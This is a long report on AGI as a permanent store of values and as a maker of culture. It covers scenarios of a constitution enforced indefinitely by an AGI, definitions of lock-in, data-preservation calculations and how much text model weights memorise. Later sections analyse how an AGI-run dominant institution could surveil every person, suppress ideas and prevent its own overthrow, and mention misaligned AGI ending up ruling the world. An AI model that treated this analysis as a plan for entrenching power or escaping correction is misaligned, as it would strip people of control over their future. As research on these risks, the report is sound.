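# Advanced AI as a permanent store of information and as a maker of culture: scenarios, evidence and long-term stakes

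## Two scenarios and the ideas they rest on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do every task at least as well, and as cheaply, as any particular human. This report covers two ideas about how AGI might affect the long-run future. The first is that AI could keep information intact for millions of years or longer, especially specifications of values and laws that would continue to govern whoever is alive then. The second is that AI could replace people as the makers, carriers and selectors of culture, meaning the beliefs, practices, values, art, media and knowledge that people learn from one another.

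Interest in such long spans of time comes largely from longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Longtermists care how long a change lasts because one that lasted as long as civilisation would affect everyone who lived in that time. According to Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), humanity could survive for billions of years.

### A constitution and a song

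*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a scenario in which a constitution becomes permanent. After AGI arrives, a single country, company, alliance or world government dominates the world. Its leaders want their constitution to hold indefinitely, so they train an AGI to understand and enforce it. They then give the AGI the power to do this, either by letting it run the country or by building military and police robots that obey the constitution and defer to the AGI when the constitution's meaning is unclear. They store copies of the AGI's neural weights (the numbers that determine how the network behaves) in several places, so that no local disaster can destroy them all. Other AI systems will learn and change as they work, so the regime periodically reloads the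 original AGI to check that its successors still pursue the same goal.

Suppose this constitution gives every citizen one vote, and 400,000 years later people learn to copy their own minds. The founders never considered whether each copy gets a vote. With a paper constitution, their descendants would have to argue over the wording, but here they can reload the AGI as it was when the founders approved it, explain mind-copying, and ask. The police robots then enforce the answer. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of leaving the Supreme Court to interpret the US Constitution.

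The other scenario could come about without founders or a plan. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence in small steps as AI takes over their roles, describes a world in which AI systems generate most entertainment and teaching material and also choose and interpret it for each person. For example, an AI system might compose a song for one listener. Another system might then recommend it to a few million more, many of whom discuss it with AI companions whose opinions they have come to respect. Some human songwriters still work, in niche markets or as directors of AI systems, and a growing number write with AI listeners in mind, much as people who make videos today cater to recommendation algorithms. In the most extreme version, cultural systems "operate primarily for and between AI systems", and many songs never reach a person.

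Neither scenario requires the other. Machine-made culture can be as short-lived as any other kind, so the song might be gone by the evening. The AGI that protects the constitution doesn't need to create any culture.

### Four senses of "preserving information"

The claim that the AGI has "preserved" the constitution could mean any of four things. *Survival* means that the bits, ink or carved signs still exist. *Legibility* means that someone can still read the text and work out what it requires in a given case. *Acceptance* means that someone still holds the values it expresses. *Enforcement* means that someone has the power to make others comply with it.

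Hammurabi, king of Babylon in the eighteenth century BC, had his laws carved in stone, and the inscription survives. For well over a thousand years nobody could read cuneiform, the script he used, until scholars deciphered it in the nineteenth century. The laws are legible again, but nobody now feels bound by them and no court applies them.

Survival looks like the easiest of the four for digital systems. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, relies on digital error correction, which stores data with enough redundancy that a computer can detect and restore damaged bits. It also relies on keeping copies in many locations, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could destroy them all.

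Legibility comes in degrees, and it is where an AGI differs most from a hard disk. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of the Bible, which anyone can read, though nobody can determine what its writers would have thought about a moral dilemma raised by a new technology, because they did not record enough of their views. An AGI could spend years asking the founders about edge cases before they died, and could answer questions afterwards. A whole-brain emulation, a copy of a human mind that runs as software, would preserve still more. But if an AGI's values are spread across many heuristics and habits of thought, as human values seem to be, new experience might shift them even while the text of the constitution is preserved exactly. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure about this part of their case, known as value drift.

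Acceptance and enforcement can partly replace each other. *What is lock-in*, by the research group Formation Research, summarises Ord's three kinds of terrible society from which humanity might never recover. In an "enforced" dystopia, a small group imposes an order that the rest reject. In a "desired" dystopia, people mistakenly want the order. Almost nobody supports an "undesired" dystopia, but it persists because the structure of society makes it almost impossible for people to coordinate to change it. MacAskill thinks that a dictatorship after AGI would probably rest on acceptance, since its rulers could design the next generation of minds, most of them artificial, to endorse the regime. They would not need to watch their subjects if they were certain that none would rebel.

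A calculation of how rarely bits decay can help us judge whether information will survive, but not whether anyone in a million years will understand it, agree with it or obey it.

### How culture evolves, and where machines enter

Researchers who study cultural evolution call competing forms of a belief, practice, value or work cultural variants, and explain cultural change through three processes. Variation occurs when different forms arise through exploration or new combinations of old forms. Transmission occurs when one individual learns a form from another by observation or teaching, usually with some loss. Selection occurs when people adopt some forms more than others because they are useful, popular or fit the existing culture. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) illustrates all three with examples from Europe between 1300 and 1600: gunpowder from China added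 a variant that changed warfare, the printing press changed transmission, and the Renaissance taste for Classical ideas changed selection.

The same paper defines machine culture as culture that machines generate or mediate, and argues that machines now affect all of these processes.

Its example of variation is AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five in 2016. In the second game, its 37th move was one that it estimated a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing. AlphaGo had first learned by imitating human games and then by playing against itself, trying uncertain moves and keeping what worked. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, skipped the human games and reached superhuman strength after 4.9 million games against itself in three days. Human players then improved too. The quality of professional moves, as measured by a later program, had barely improved from 1950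 to 2016, and then rose quickly. Some of the rise came from players copying AlphaGo, and some from players inventing moves unlike both the old human ones and the machine's, so in this case machine variation led to more human variation. Go is an easy case, though, because its rules determine who has won, and no such rule exists for songs or political arguments. Brinkmann and colleagues contrasted AlphaGo with the language models of 2023, which mainly learned to reproduce what people had already written.

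Chatbots are the example of transmission. A language model learns from a large body of human text and passes some of that culture on to a student who asks it a question. It stores culture as a book does and can also explain it as a teacher does, so it adds to legibility as well as survival. Many models also repeat biases in their training text, such as assuming a gender for nurses and doctors. Models handle poorly documented languages badly, so people who use them to polish their prose could gradually erode those languages.

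Recommender systems are an example of selection because they influence which variants people see without creating new ones. When Twitter, now X, began suggesting accounts to follow, those that were already the most popular gained disproportionately. Platforms often tune these systems to hold attention, which tends to favour emotionally and morally charged material, and creators adjust their work accordingly. People also select when they choose between chatbots or rate a model's answers during training. Neither kind of selection necessarily favours truth, which Ord calls "only one contributor" to an idea's ability to spread and persist.

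None of this yet amounts to the scenario of the machine-made song. Brinkmann and colleagues expect a hybrid future, in which people and machines produce theories, art and industrial processes together. *Gradual Disempowerment* goes further. Its argument depends on the fact that culture still needed people to spread it under every earlier technology. A later section discusses this argument.

Some researchers object to describing AI as a maker of culture. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, report the view of Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans that large models are a cultural and social technology, closer to markets, bureaucracies and the printing press than to intelligent agents. On this view, a model summarises and rearranges what people have made, and loses some of it. That may well be the right description of many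 current systems. It weakens the machine-culture scenario less than one might expect, because variation, transmission and selection can all occur without anything that deserves to be called an author. Guilbeault and colleagues share the view and still expect AI to bring new evolutionary dynamics into culture. The objection is more serious for the constitution scenario, because the guardian of a constitution has to pursue a goal, and a system that only rearranges text does not yet do that.

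### What counts as lock-in

Writers on both scenarios use the term "lock-in", but not all in the same sense. *AGI and Lock-in* counts a feature of humanity's long-term future as locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before that time and much less uncertain afterwards, because far fewer possibilities still have a non-trivial probability. These probabilities are those of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours and so knows far more than we do, but who still cannot predict things like the weather.

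Value lock-in is the special case that matters most here. Before it happens, powerful actors might end up with many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt values from outside it. The definition also covers lock-ins that eventually end, if they last at least millions of years and substantially affect how good the future is.

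Ord defines lock-in by the ability to change the future. Finnveden and colleagues quote him as saying that it occurs when key aspects of a civilisation's future "are almost impossible to change". He also uses the word for disasters in general, including extinction, and writes of humanity "getting locked into a bad set of futures".

The constitutional AGI shows how the two definitions differ. It controls the weapons and the archives, so in one sense it could rewrite the constitution tomorrow, but it never will, because its makers built it not to want to. Whether change is almost impossible, as Ord's definition requires, depends on whether the AGI counts among those whose options matter. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reject his definition because such questions are so hard to settle. On their own definition, the values are locked in because change is very improbable. MacAskill similarly objects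 that a definition requiring a state nobody can leave will miss rulers who could change their views but don't, whom he counts among the central cases.

Finnveden and colleagues admit that their probabilistic definition does not distinguish a society that rashly fixes its current best guess from one that is open to changing its mind but unlikely to, because it has reflected for so long. Ord's definition does distinguish them, since the reflective society can still change. The probabilistic definition seems better for predicting what will happen, but judging whether an outcome is acceptable will also require something like Ord's idea.

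Formation Research proposes a simpler definition, under which a feature is locked in if it stays stable, within some margin of error, for a long time. The Great Wall of China and the pyramids of Giza qualify. MacAskill's essay gives reasons for a definition to cover more than stability. A society could settle permanently into cycles of boom and bust, always changing but staying within a narrow range. Or one country could become the world's sole dominant power. Even if its government then changed beyond recognition, the future could still differ from what it would have been under a rival.

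He therefore prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". An effect is persistently path-dependent if history could easily have gone another way, the effect lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and it predictably changes how valuable we should expect the future to be. Lock-in is a high degree of persistent path-dependence, with no sharp line between the two. He means the term to answer the wash-out objection, the claim that the effects of our present actions, except perhaps extinction, fade or become unpredictable over very long times.

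### How the scenarios combine

Who makes culture and whether values stay fixed are separate questions, so there are four combinations. "Values" in the table means the values of those who hold power.

| | Values change | Values stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| **People make most culture** | Human history so far: each generation writes its own songs and revises some of its parents' morals. | People write every novel and sermon, while an AGI enforces one constitution for a million years. |
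| **Machines make most culture** | AI systems write, recommend and discuss most stories, and what the stories praise shifts from year to year. | AI systems write every story, and a stored charter settles for good what any of them may praise. |

Some combinations would be under more strain than others. If people write freely under a fixed constitution, some will eventually write against it, and the constitution will then depend on enforcement or on limits to what people may write and think. Finnveden and colleagues mention an extreme option of this kind, in which an institution halts progress in philosophy to keep its values from drifting. If machines make the culture under a fixed constitution, the strain could be smaller, because the same machines could also raise each generation to accept the constitution.

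Machine-made culture can involve a lock-in even if its values keep changing. If the move to machine authorship ruled out most of the values that people might otherwise have come to hold, the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* would apply from that moment.

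## Calculations of how long data can be kept intact

In MacAskill's scenario, people reload a 400,000-year-old AGI to ask what their constitution requires. They can rely on its answer only if its weights are still the ones the founders approved. But cosmic rays flip bits in memory chips, disks wear out, and operators overwrite the wrong file. With a few assumptions about how often these failures happen, we can calculate how much spare storage is needed to keep repairing the damage.

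### One petabyte for a billion years

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden and colleagues at Forethought, refers to a short calculation for one petabyte, which is 10¹⁵ bytes or 8 × 10¹⁵ bits. The calculation uses an error rate for ordinary working memory (RAM), which is probably less stable than most storage. Each bit has a chance of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per day of flipping from 0 to 1 or back. The computer keeps N copies of each bit and resets them all to the majority value once a day.

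With a single copy (N = 1), there is no other copy to compare it with, so errors build up uncorrected. A billion years is 3.65 × 10¹¹ days, so the chance that a given bit never flips is exp(−1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ × 3.65 × 10¹¹), or about 0.4%, and nearly the whole petabyte would turn to noise.

With N = 3, an error survives the daily vote only if two of the three copies flip on the same day. There are three ways to choose the two, so the chance is 3 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)², or about 7 × 10⁻²² a day. Over a billion years this adds up to about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each bit. A petabyte has 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, so about two million of them would still be wrong.

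With N = 5, three copies of a bit would have to flip on the same day to cause an error. There are ten ways to choose the three, so the daily chance is 10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³, or about 3 × 10⁻³². Multiplying by the number of days in a billion years and the number of bits in a petabyte gives 0.0001, so the data has a 99.99% chance of lasting that long without a single wrong bit.

Two more copies would be enough to handle a much higher error rate. If bits flipped a hundred times as often, five copies would leave about a hundred errors, but seven would reduce the expected number to less than one millionth. The time between votes also matters, because flips accumulate until the computer corrects them. Voting once a month with five copies raises the chance of at least one error from 0.01% to about 8.5%.

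Voting can't protect data from an earthquake that wrecks the whole computer, so the calculation adds complete copies at five sites. It assumes that each site has a 0.1% chance per day of losing its copy, or about one loss every three years, which seems pessimistic for a careful operator. Staff replace a lost copy within a day, so the data disappear only if all five sites fail on the same day. The chance of this on any given day is 0.001⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵, which gives the data a 99.96% chance of surviving a billion years. With five copies of each bit at each site, protecting one petabyte takes 25 petabytes of storage. A civilisation could hardly store everything this way, but it could easily do so for a few crucial files.

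Repeating every bit is also inefficient. According to information theory's noisy-channel theorem, a good enough code can make errors in a long message arbitrarily rare while lengthening the message by only a small constant factor, and the best codes now come close to the theoretical limit. Finnveden and colleagues extend the argument to computation, since an AGI has to run as well as be stored. Engineers can split a computation into steps, run each step on several machines and pass on the most common output. This increases the number of operations from *w* to a number proportional to *w* log *w*, which is manageable even for very large *w*.

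These calculations assume that someone keeps supplying electricity and new hardware. A disk left in a vault would gain little from error correction, because its magnetism would fade everywhere at once.

### Copies that grow with the logarithm of time

A fixed number of copies will eventually all fail together, however small the yearly risk. In *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) ask how fast the number of copies must grow for the data to have some chance of lasting forever.

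Suppose that each copy has an independent chance μ of destruction in each period, and that the survivors replace any copies lost. If there are *n*(*t*) copies in period *t*, the chance of losing them all in that period is μ raised to the power *n*(*t*). The probability of surviving every period is

$$P=\prod_{t=1}^{\infty}\left(1-\mu^{n(t)}\right)$$

If the number of copies, *n*, never changes, the data have the same chance of surviving each period. Because that chance is below one, the probability that they last forever, *P*, is zero. *P* is above zero only if the chances of total loss shrink fast enough that their sum over all periods is finite. *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) had already shown that adding one copy a year is enough. Even if each copy has a 50% chance of failing every year, the data then last forever with a probability of about 0.29.

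Sandberg and Armstrong prove that much slower growth will do. Let *n*(*t*) = *c* ln *t*, where *c* is a constant. The chance of total loss in period *t* becomes

$$\mu^{c\ln t}=t^{-c\ln(1/\mu)}$$

The sum of these powers of *t* is finite only if the exponent is below −1, so *c* must be greater than 1/ln(1/μ). When μ is 0.1, *c* must exceed about 0.43, so the archive must add slightly more than one copy each time its age increases tenfold. After a billion periods it would hold just over nine copies. Real archives hold whole copies and start with at least one, but these adjustments do not change whether the sum is finite.

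Near the threshold, the chance that the data will last forever is above zero but still low. Adding copies faster raises it a great deal. If μ = 0.1 and the archive holds three copies plus two more for every tenfold increase in age, the chance of total loss in period *t* is 0.001/*t*². These chances add up to about 0.0016 over all time, so the data would last forever with a probability of about 99.8%. The archive would need only 21 copies after a billion periods. A constant eleven copies would be enough for a 99% chance of lasting a billion periods.

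### One event that destroys every copy

These results multiply small chances together, which is correct only if the copies fail independently. In a common-cause failure, one event, such as the giant comet in Eubanks's example, destroys or corrupts many copies at once. If such an event has a constant yearly chance, however small, the probability of survival shrinks towards zero over time no matter how many copies there are.

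If λ is the yearly chance of an event that destroys everything, the data survive *T* years with probability exp(−λ*T*). For 99% survival over a billion years, λ must be below about 10⁻¹¹, or one such event in a hundred billion years, which is about seven times the age of the universe. For a million years, the limit is 10⁻⁸, or one event in a hundred million years.

The five-site calculation is very sensitive to the chance that a single event destroys all five sites. Suppose that chance were one in a trillion on any given day, a billionth of the chance assumed for losing one site. The probability of the data lasting a billion years would fall from 99.96% to 69%.

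Partial dependence between copies does less harm. If half the copies always share the same fate and the rest are independent, Sandberg and Armstrong's formula requires roughly twice as many copies, and their number can still grow logarithmically. Even if the same protection required the square of the original number, the number would still grow very slowly. But Sandberg and Armstrong expect risks that affect all copies identically to dominate in practice, because adding copies soon makes the other risks negligible.

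Some of these shared risks come from the archive itself. The system that looks for lost copies may fail to notice a loss, or may copy a damaged version over the good ones. Sandberg and Armstrong suggest using several independent management systems, with a further system to replace those that fail, in a hierarchy that slowly gains levels. Other shared risks come from outside, such as an unstable star. In the very long run, matter may no longer be able to hold information.

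The assumption that λ is constant may be too pessimistic. Sandberg and Armstrong also consider risks that decline. If the yearly risk falls faster than in inverse proportion to time, its total over all future years is finite, and the data can survive without an ever-growing number of copies. A civilisation that spread to other stars might reduce the risk from comets and earthquakes this quickly. Distance protects less against a faulty software update or a ruler's order to erase every copy, because both can be sent wherever the copies are.

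### Why nobody can test a petabyte for a century

In *Bit Preservation* (2010), David Rosenthal, who worked on digital archives at Stanford University Libraries, makes a more practical objection. He considers a much more modest goal than keeping a petabyte for a billion years: a 50% chance of keeping one undamaged for a century. He treats bits like radioactive atoms, each with a half-life after which it has a 50% chance of having flipped. To meet the goal, that half-life would have to be 8 × 10¹⁷ years, about 60 million times the age of the universe.

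Engineers would have to watch about a thousand petabyte systems for a year to test whether a storage system is this good. If the systems only just met the standard, about five would show a single flipped bit. The engineers would also have to check every bit against its correct value, with less than one chance in 10¹⁹ of any mistake. Moving data to new machines every few years does not make the target easier to reach, because the number of bits at risk each year stays the same and every move can introduce new errors.

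Manufacturers' reliability figures come from models. Sun Microsystems claimed that its ST5800 would run for an average of 2.4 million years before losing data. Rosenthal points out that this average would still be correct if three machines in ten lost data in their first year and the others lasted long enough to make up for it. He estimated that a hypothetical rival firm claiming 2.4 million years, give or take 0.4 million, would have a 17% chance of seeing any data loss if it watched its entire production for ten years. After a version of his article appeared in ACM Queue, a statistician commented that the chance was about 0.02% on the firm's own figures. Rosenthal accepted the correction and noted that it strengthened his case, since an experiment that will almost certainly show no failures cannot distinguish an excellent system from a merely good one.

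Measurements of real systems fell far short of the century standard. At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, a program wrote about 9.7 × 10¹⁶ bytes to various data stores and checked them over six months. Just over one byte in a billion was permanently wrong, with no error recorded, which implies a half-life of at most about 200 million years. Another study followed 1.5 million drives from the storage company NetApp for 41 months and found over 400,000 incidents of silent corruption. The company's arrays held spare data to repair such damage, but in over 30,000 cases the corruption went undetected until the system was already rebuilding lost data.

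The error rate in the billion-year calculation corresponds to a half-life of about 130 million years, so it is no more optimistic than CERN's measurements. The calculation's weak point is its assumption that copies fail independently. Rosenthal reports that storage errors cluster in space and time, and that every study of storage software he cites found bugs that could destroy data. Operator error reportedly caused three-quarters of the data losses at the San Diego Supercomputer Center over twenty years. Five copies on the same kind of machine, with the same software and staff, therefore give much less protection than five independent copies.

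Operators could at least check for correlated errors while the archive was running. In the five petabytes at one site, the assumed error rate would flip about 600,000 bits a day, but two copies of the same bit should flip on the same day only about once in 150 years. If such double flips happened every month, the staff would know that their copies were not independent, probably long before three copies failed together. This check would not reveal the risk of a rare catastrophe that gave no warning.

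Rosenthal calls preservation "fundamentally a question of budgets", because society keeps wanting to store more than it will pay to protect. This argument has less force for a rich regime that wants to preserve a single petabyte, but his argument about testing still applies in full.

### What simulated archives say about repair

Archivists can use simulations to compare preservation strategies even if they can't prove that any of them meets the target. *Selecting efficient and reliable preservation strategies* (Altman and Landau, 2019) reports hundreds of thousands of simulations of a collection of 10,000 documents. The model has four layers of failure: faults in small sections of a disk, local disturbances such as broken air conditioning, the loss of a whole storage provider, and shocks such as recessions or wars that remove several providers at once.

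Altman and Landau's main finding is that checking and repair matter more than the number of copies. If nobody checked the copies, no reasonable number of them prevented serious losses over long periods, because damage built up unseen until every copy of some documents was bad. Three copies with a yearly audit did better than five without one. Five copies with a yearly audit had few or no losses over a century across the range of disk quality that they think plausible.

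The audit has to cover every document. An archive that picks documents to check at random, and may pick the same one twice, will miss about 37% of them on average if it makes as many checks as it has documents. Altman and Landau recommend checking a different 2% each week, so that the whole collection is checked every year.

Firms also disappear, often within a decade. Five copies audited yearly can last 30 to 100 years only if the storage providers have half-lives of at least eight to ten years, which Altman and Landau consider optimistic. More frequent checks help, and they take little work because testing a few documents is enough to show whether a provider still has the collection. In the hardest case they report, frequent shocks each remove three providers at once. Even nine copies checked monthly could not prevent total loss within ten years, but eight copies checked weekly might.

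These simulations support the daily votes in the billion-year calculation, since fast repair was the main protection against simultaneous failures. The greatest danger in the simulations was shared vulnerabilities. Two storage companies that look independent may rent space from the same third firm or be subject to the same government. Someone may also attack the auditors. If an attacker controls two auditors, a system needs at least seven servers to outvote the false reports, and at least ten if shocks can also remove three servers at once.

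Altman and Landau had little good data on how often sections of a disk fail, so their estimates of how many copies are needed depend on the ranges of failure rates they assumed. They also simulated only decades and centuries, and a million years would leave much more time for a shock that their model doesn't include.

The same methods can protect the keys and software needed to read a file. An encrypted archive becomes useless if every copy of its key is lost, so Altman and Landau recommend keeping at least four copies of the key, stored apart from the data and checked monthly. For file formats, they suggest keeping several independent programs that can read each format and testing them regularly. The software that runs a stored AGI would need the same protection, because without it the AGI's weights are only a list of numbers.

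### Disks that need care and glass that does not

Altman and Landau cite annual failure rates of about 1.25% to 4% for hard drives in professional use, and most drives are designed to last three to five years. Passive media, such as glass, photographic film and etched metal, store data as physical marks that last without power. Microsoft Research's Silica system uses very short laser pulses to write microscopic marks inside glass and reads them with a microscope.

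*Laser writing in glass for dense, fast and efficient archival data storage* (Allison, Anderson and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026) describes a square plate of glass, 12 centimetres across and 2 millimetres thick, that holds 4.8 terabytes in 301 layers. A petabyte would fill a little over 200 plates. At the writing speed of 65.9 megabits a second reported in Nature Asia's *Glass offers a clear method for long-term data storage* (2026), one machine would need almost four years to write a petabyte. Black, who directed the research, writes in *Project Silica* (2026) that one advantage of glass is that it needs no routine copying or repair. The research ended in 2025, and Black says the laser is the only remaining obstacle to a commercial product.

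Microsoft's tests suggest that the data would last more than 10,000 years. Nobody has observed this, of course. Researchers heat the material, measure how quickly the marks fade and extrapolate to lower temperatures. *High-capacity optical long data memory based on enhanced Young's modulus*, which reports on a different kind of glass storage, gives the formula, known as the Arrhenius law:

$$L=A\exp\left(\frac{E_a}{k_BT}\right)$$

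Here *L* is the lifetime at absolute temperature *T*, *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant, *E*<sub>a</sub> is the energy barrier that the decay process must overcome, and *A* is a constant for the material. Because the barrier is in the exponent, a small error in it greatly changes the calculated lifetime. Suppose a mark lasts one week at 500 kelvin (227 °C). If the barrier is 1 electronvolt, the mark should last about 100,000 years at 300 kelvin, close to room temperature. If the barrier is 0.9 electronvolts, it should last only about 21,000 years.

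The formula also covers only the process that heating speeds up. According to Nature Asia, the Silica estimate of 10,000 years leaves out mechanical stress and chemical corrosion, but it is for glass kept at 290 °C. The marks should therefore fade more slowly at room temperature. The paper's ageing tests used borosilicate, a cheaper glass. A borosilicate plate holds about 2 terabytes, according to Black.

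| Storage | Reported figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Hard drives in professional use | 1.25% to 4% fail each year | Observed failures |
| CERN's data stores, 2007 | About one byte in a billion permanently corrupted in six months | Measurement |
| Sun ST5800 | 2.4 million years on average before a data loss | Model |
| Gold nanorods in hybrid glass | Over 650 years at room temperature | Extrapolation from heating |
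| Silica, in borosilicate glass | Over 10,000 years | Extrapolation from heating |

Even if the Silica estimate is right, someone would have to rewrite the plates about a hundred times in a million years, and 100,000 times in a billion. Glass would make the biggest difference during a period of neglect. If a civilisation stopped maintaining its computers for three centuries, it would probably lose the data on its disks, but the plates could still be readable. A power cut or a bad software update would not harm the plates. An archive that already has several copies on disk may gain more from one copy in glass than from another disk, because the glass copy is less likely to fail for the same reason as the others.

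### Model weights as an archive

An AI's weights are easy to protect. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with 8 billion parameters that takes up about 32 gigabytes. Storing it with the 25-fold redundancy used in the billion-year calculation would take 800 gigabytes, which would fit on one glass plate.

It is much less clear that the weights could stand in for the text the model learned from. Morris and colleagues measured how much small models can store by training them on random strings, which have no patterns to learn and can be predicted only by memorising them. Each string had 64 tokens (the units of text a model reads), drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits of information and each string 704. They then calculated how many bits it would take to encode each string with the trained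 model's help, and counted the reduction from 704 as memorised. As they added strings, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at the model's capacity.

The amount of data the models stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8, so most of the bits in a weight file do not hold retrievable data. These figures are lower bounds, since training may not find the best way to store the strings. The models had at most about 20 million parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

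If the same figure holds for the 8-billion-parameter model, it can memorise about 3.6 gigabytes. It was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, or about 7 terabytes by the paper's estimate, roughly two thousand times what it can memorise. Its capacity is about 0.002 bits per training token.

Other experiments give different capacities. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, with the lower figure from tests on made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only about 0.8 bits per parameter with random labels. Even at 4 bits per parameter, the model would hold at most 4 gigabytes. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and a hundred passes through the data.

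When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full, then began to learn patterns that applied to many passages. This shift is useful in a model but would be a serious defect in an archive. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) compared three books and found that the models it tested had memorised much more of *The Great Gatsby* than of the others, and that more text could generally be extracted from larger models. A historian with only the weights might recover parts of a famous novel almost word for word, but only a plausible imitation of an obscure one. The historian could not always tell recovered text from imitation by the output alone, because a model can produce a passage without having memorised it.

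Founders who wanted to preserve their constitution would therefore do better to store its text and the record of their discussions as ordinary files next to the weights. Error correction could keep the files and the weights intact, though it would not stop value drift.

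## The argument that stored values could govern for millions of years

An intact constitution does not govern anyone, even with an intact AGI stored beside it. The regime also needs AGI systems that try to enforce the constitution, keep trying as they learn, and can defeat anyone who tries to stop them. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that all of this would be feasible. The argument has four premises:

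1. With AGI, people could preserve a detailed specification of almost any set of values, in a mind that can answer questions its makers never considered.
2. People could build AGI systems that are aligned with those values, meaning that the systems competently pursue them.
3. An institution run by such systems could keep its values from drifting.
4. If the institution had uncontested military and economic power, making it a "dominant institution", it could prevent anyone on Earth from overthrowing it and could survive natural disasters.

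Finnveden and colleagues conclude that if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could pursue its original values for at least millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. They discuss only briefly whether the powers would do this.

They call premises 1 and 4 solid and are somewhat less certain about premises 2 and 3. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they can't list every possible source of drift and rule each one out. Still, they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

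They are most confident that a society could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by simply ceasing to change. To last billions of years, it would have to leave Earth, and it might meet aliens or physical events that a few centuries of science have not revealed. Aliens aside, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and that their arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%. These estimates are for whether such a society is feasible, and the chance that one will exist could be much lower. If premises 1 and 4 were certain, and the weaker premises, 2 and 3, were independent and equally likely, premises 2 and 3 would each need a probability of about 45% to give a total of 20%.

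### Alignment and dominance

Premise 2 requires only an AGI that is good at furthering the institution's goals and whose mistakes are accidents. Such a system might misjudge a harvest, but it would never try to bring the institution down. Accidents would rarely threaten an institution that keeps copies of everything it needs all over the world.

Finnveden and colleagues wrote in October 2022 that nobody had solved this problem and that it could be very difficult. But it is easier for a regime that wants lock-in than for a company racing to sell the most capable AI. Human-level AGI would be enough for the regime. It could ban rival systems, so its own could be slow and expensive, and its engineers could spend years studying how one works. The AGI's values would not have to match the founders' exactly either. The founders might well prefer a permanent AGI ruler that shares most of their values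 to a succession of human heirs who each change something.

If alignment proves too hard, this argument for lock-in fails, but ordinary politics might not continue. Finnveden and colleagues think widespread use of misaligned AGI would more likely end with AI systems ruling the world. They do not discuss how stable that world would be.

Natural disasters threaten premise 4. Ord estimated the existential risk from them at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, humanity would have only a 37% chance of surviving them for a million years, so an AI civilisation would need to be much tougher than ours. Finnveden and colleagues argue that it would be. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions endanger people worldwide mainly by filling the air with dust, which blocks sunlight and kills crops. Machines could run on nuclear power until the dust settled. Biological pandemics would not affect them,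 and computer viruses would be less likely to evolve on their own, because error correction removes the copying errors on which biological evolution depends.

Human opponents could not bring the institution down by going on strike or refusing to fight, since AGI systems would do every essential job. They would have to attack it, and it could assign an AGI to watch each of them. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power roughly equal to a human brain's, or about $88,000 a year for each person watched. That would be far too expensive for a whole population, but the price of computation has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. At those rates, the annual cost per person would drop to $88 in about 12 to 39 years, although current chips are approaching physical limits.

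The institution might not need to watch everyone, but it would have to stop people from building weapons that could threaten it and from founding independent colonies in space. It might also have to suppress a few dangerous ideas. People could still vote on changes if the constitution allowed it. Finnveden and colleagues are most doubtful about cybersecurity, because a hack that would do limited damage in a divided world might be disastrous in a centralised one. Such a hack would be a common-cause failure, which extra copies do little to prevent.

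### Why perfect storage does not prevent drift

Error correction can't prevent value drift. An AGI that governs a changing society has to keep learning, and learning may change its values without corrupting any bits for error correction to repair.

This problem would largely disappear if engineers could keep an AGI's goals separate from the rest of its thinking, for instance in an explicit utility function, a rule that scores every outcome. They could then protect that part and let the rest learn. Human minds don't seem to have this separation. People's values also change with hunger, age and social pressure. Finnveden and colleagues think evolution produced these tendencies because they helped our ancestors reproduce, and that engineers could leave them out of an AGI if they understood how training forms its goals. But new facts and arguments can also change people's values, and an AGI can't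 do without new facts and arguments.

Goals can also change because the concepts used to state them change. In the example of the constitution that gives every citizen one vote, the founders' AGI learned what a citizen is when everyone had one body and one set of memories. Once people can copy their minds, this concept no longer determines how many citizens there are. The AGI has to extend the concept, and could do so in several ways while remembering every word of the constitution.

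### What it costs to prevent drift

The simplest remedy is to reload the original AGI whenever a hard question comes up, as MacAskill proposes. The reloaded copy has had no time to drift, but it has no information about the last 400,000 years, so someone has to choose which facts to give it, and that choice could determine its answer.

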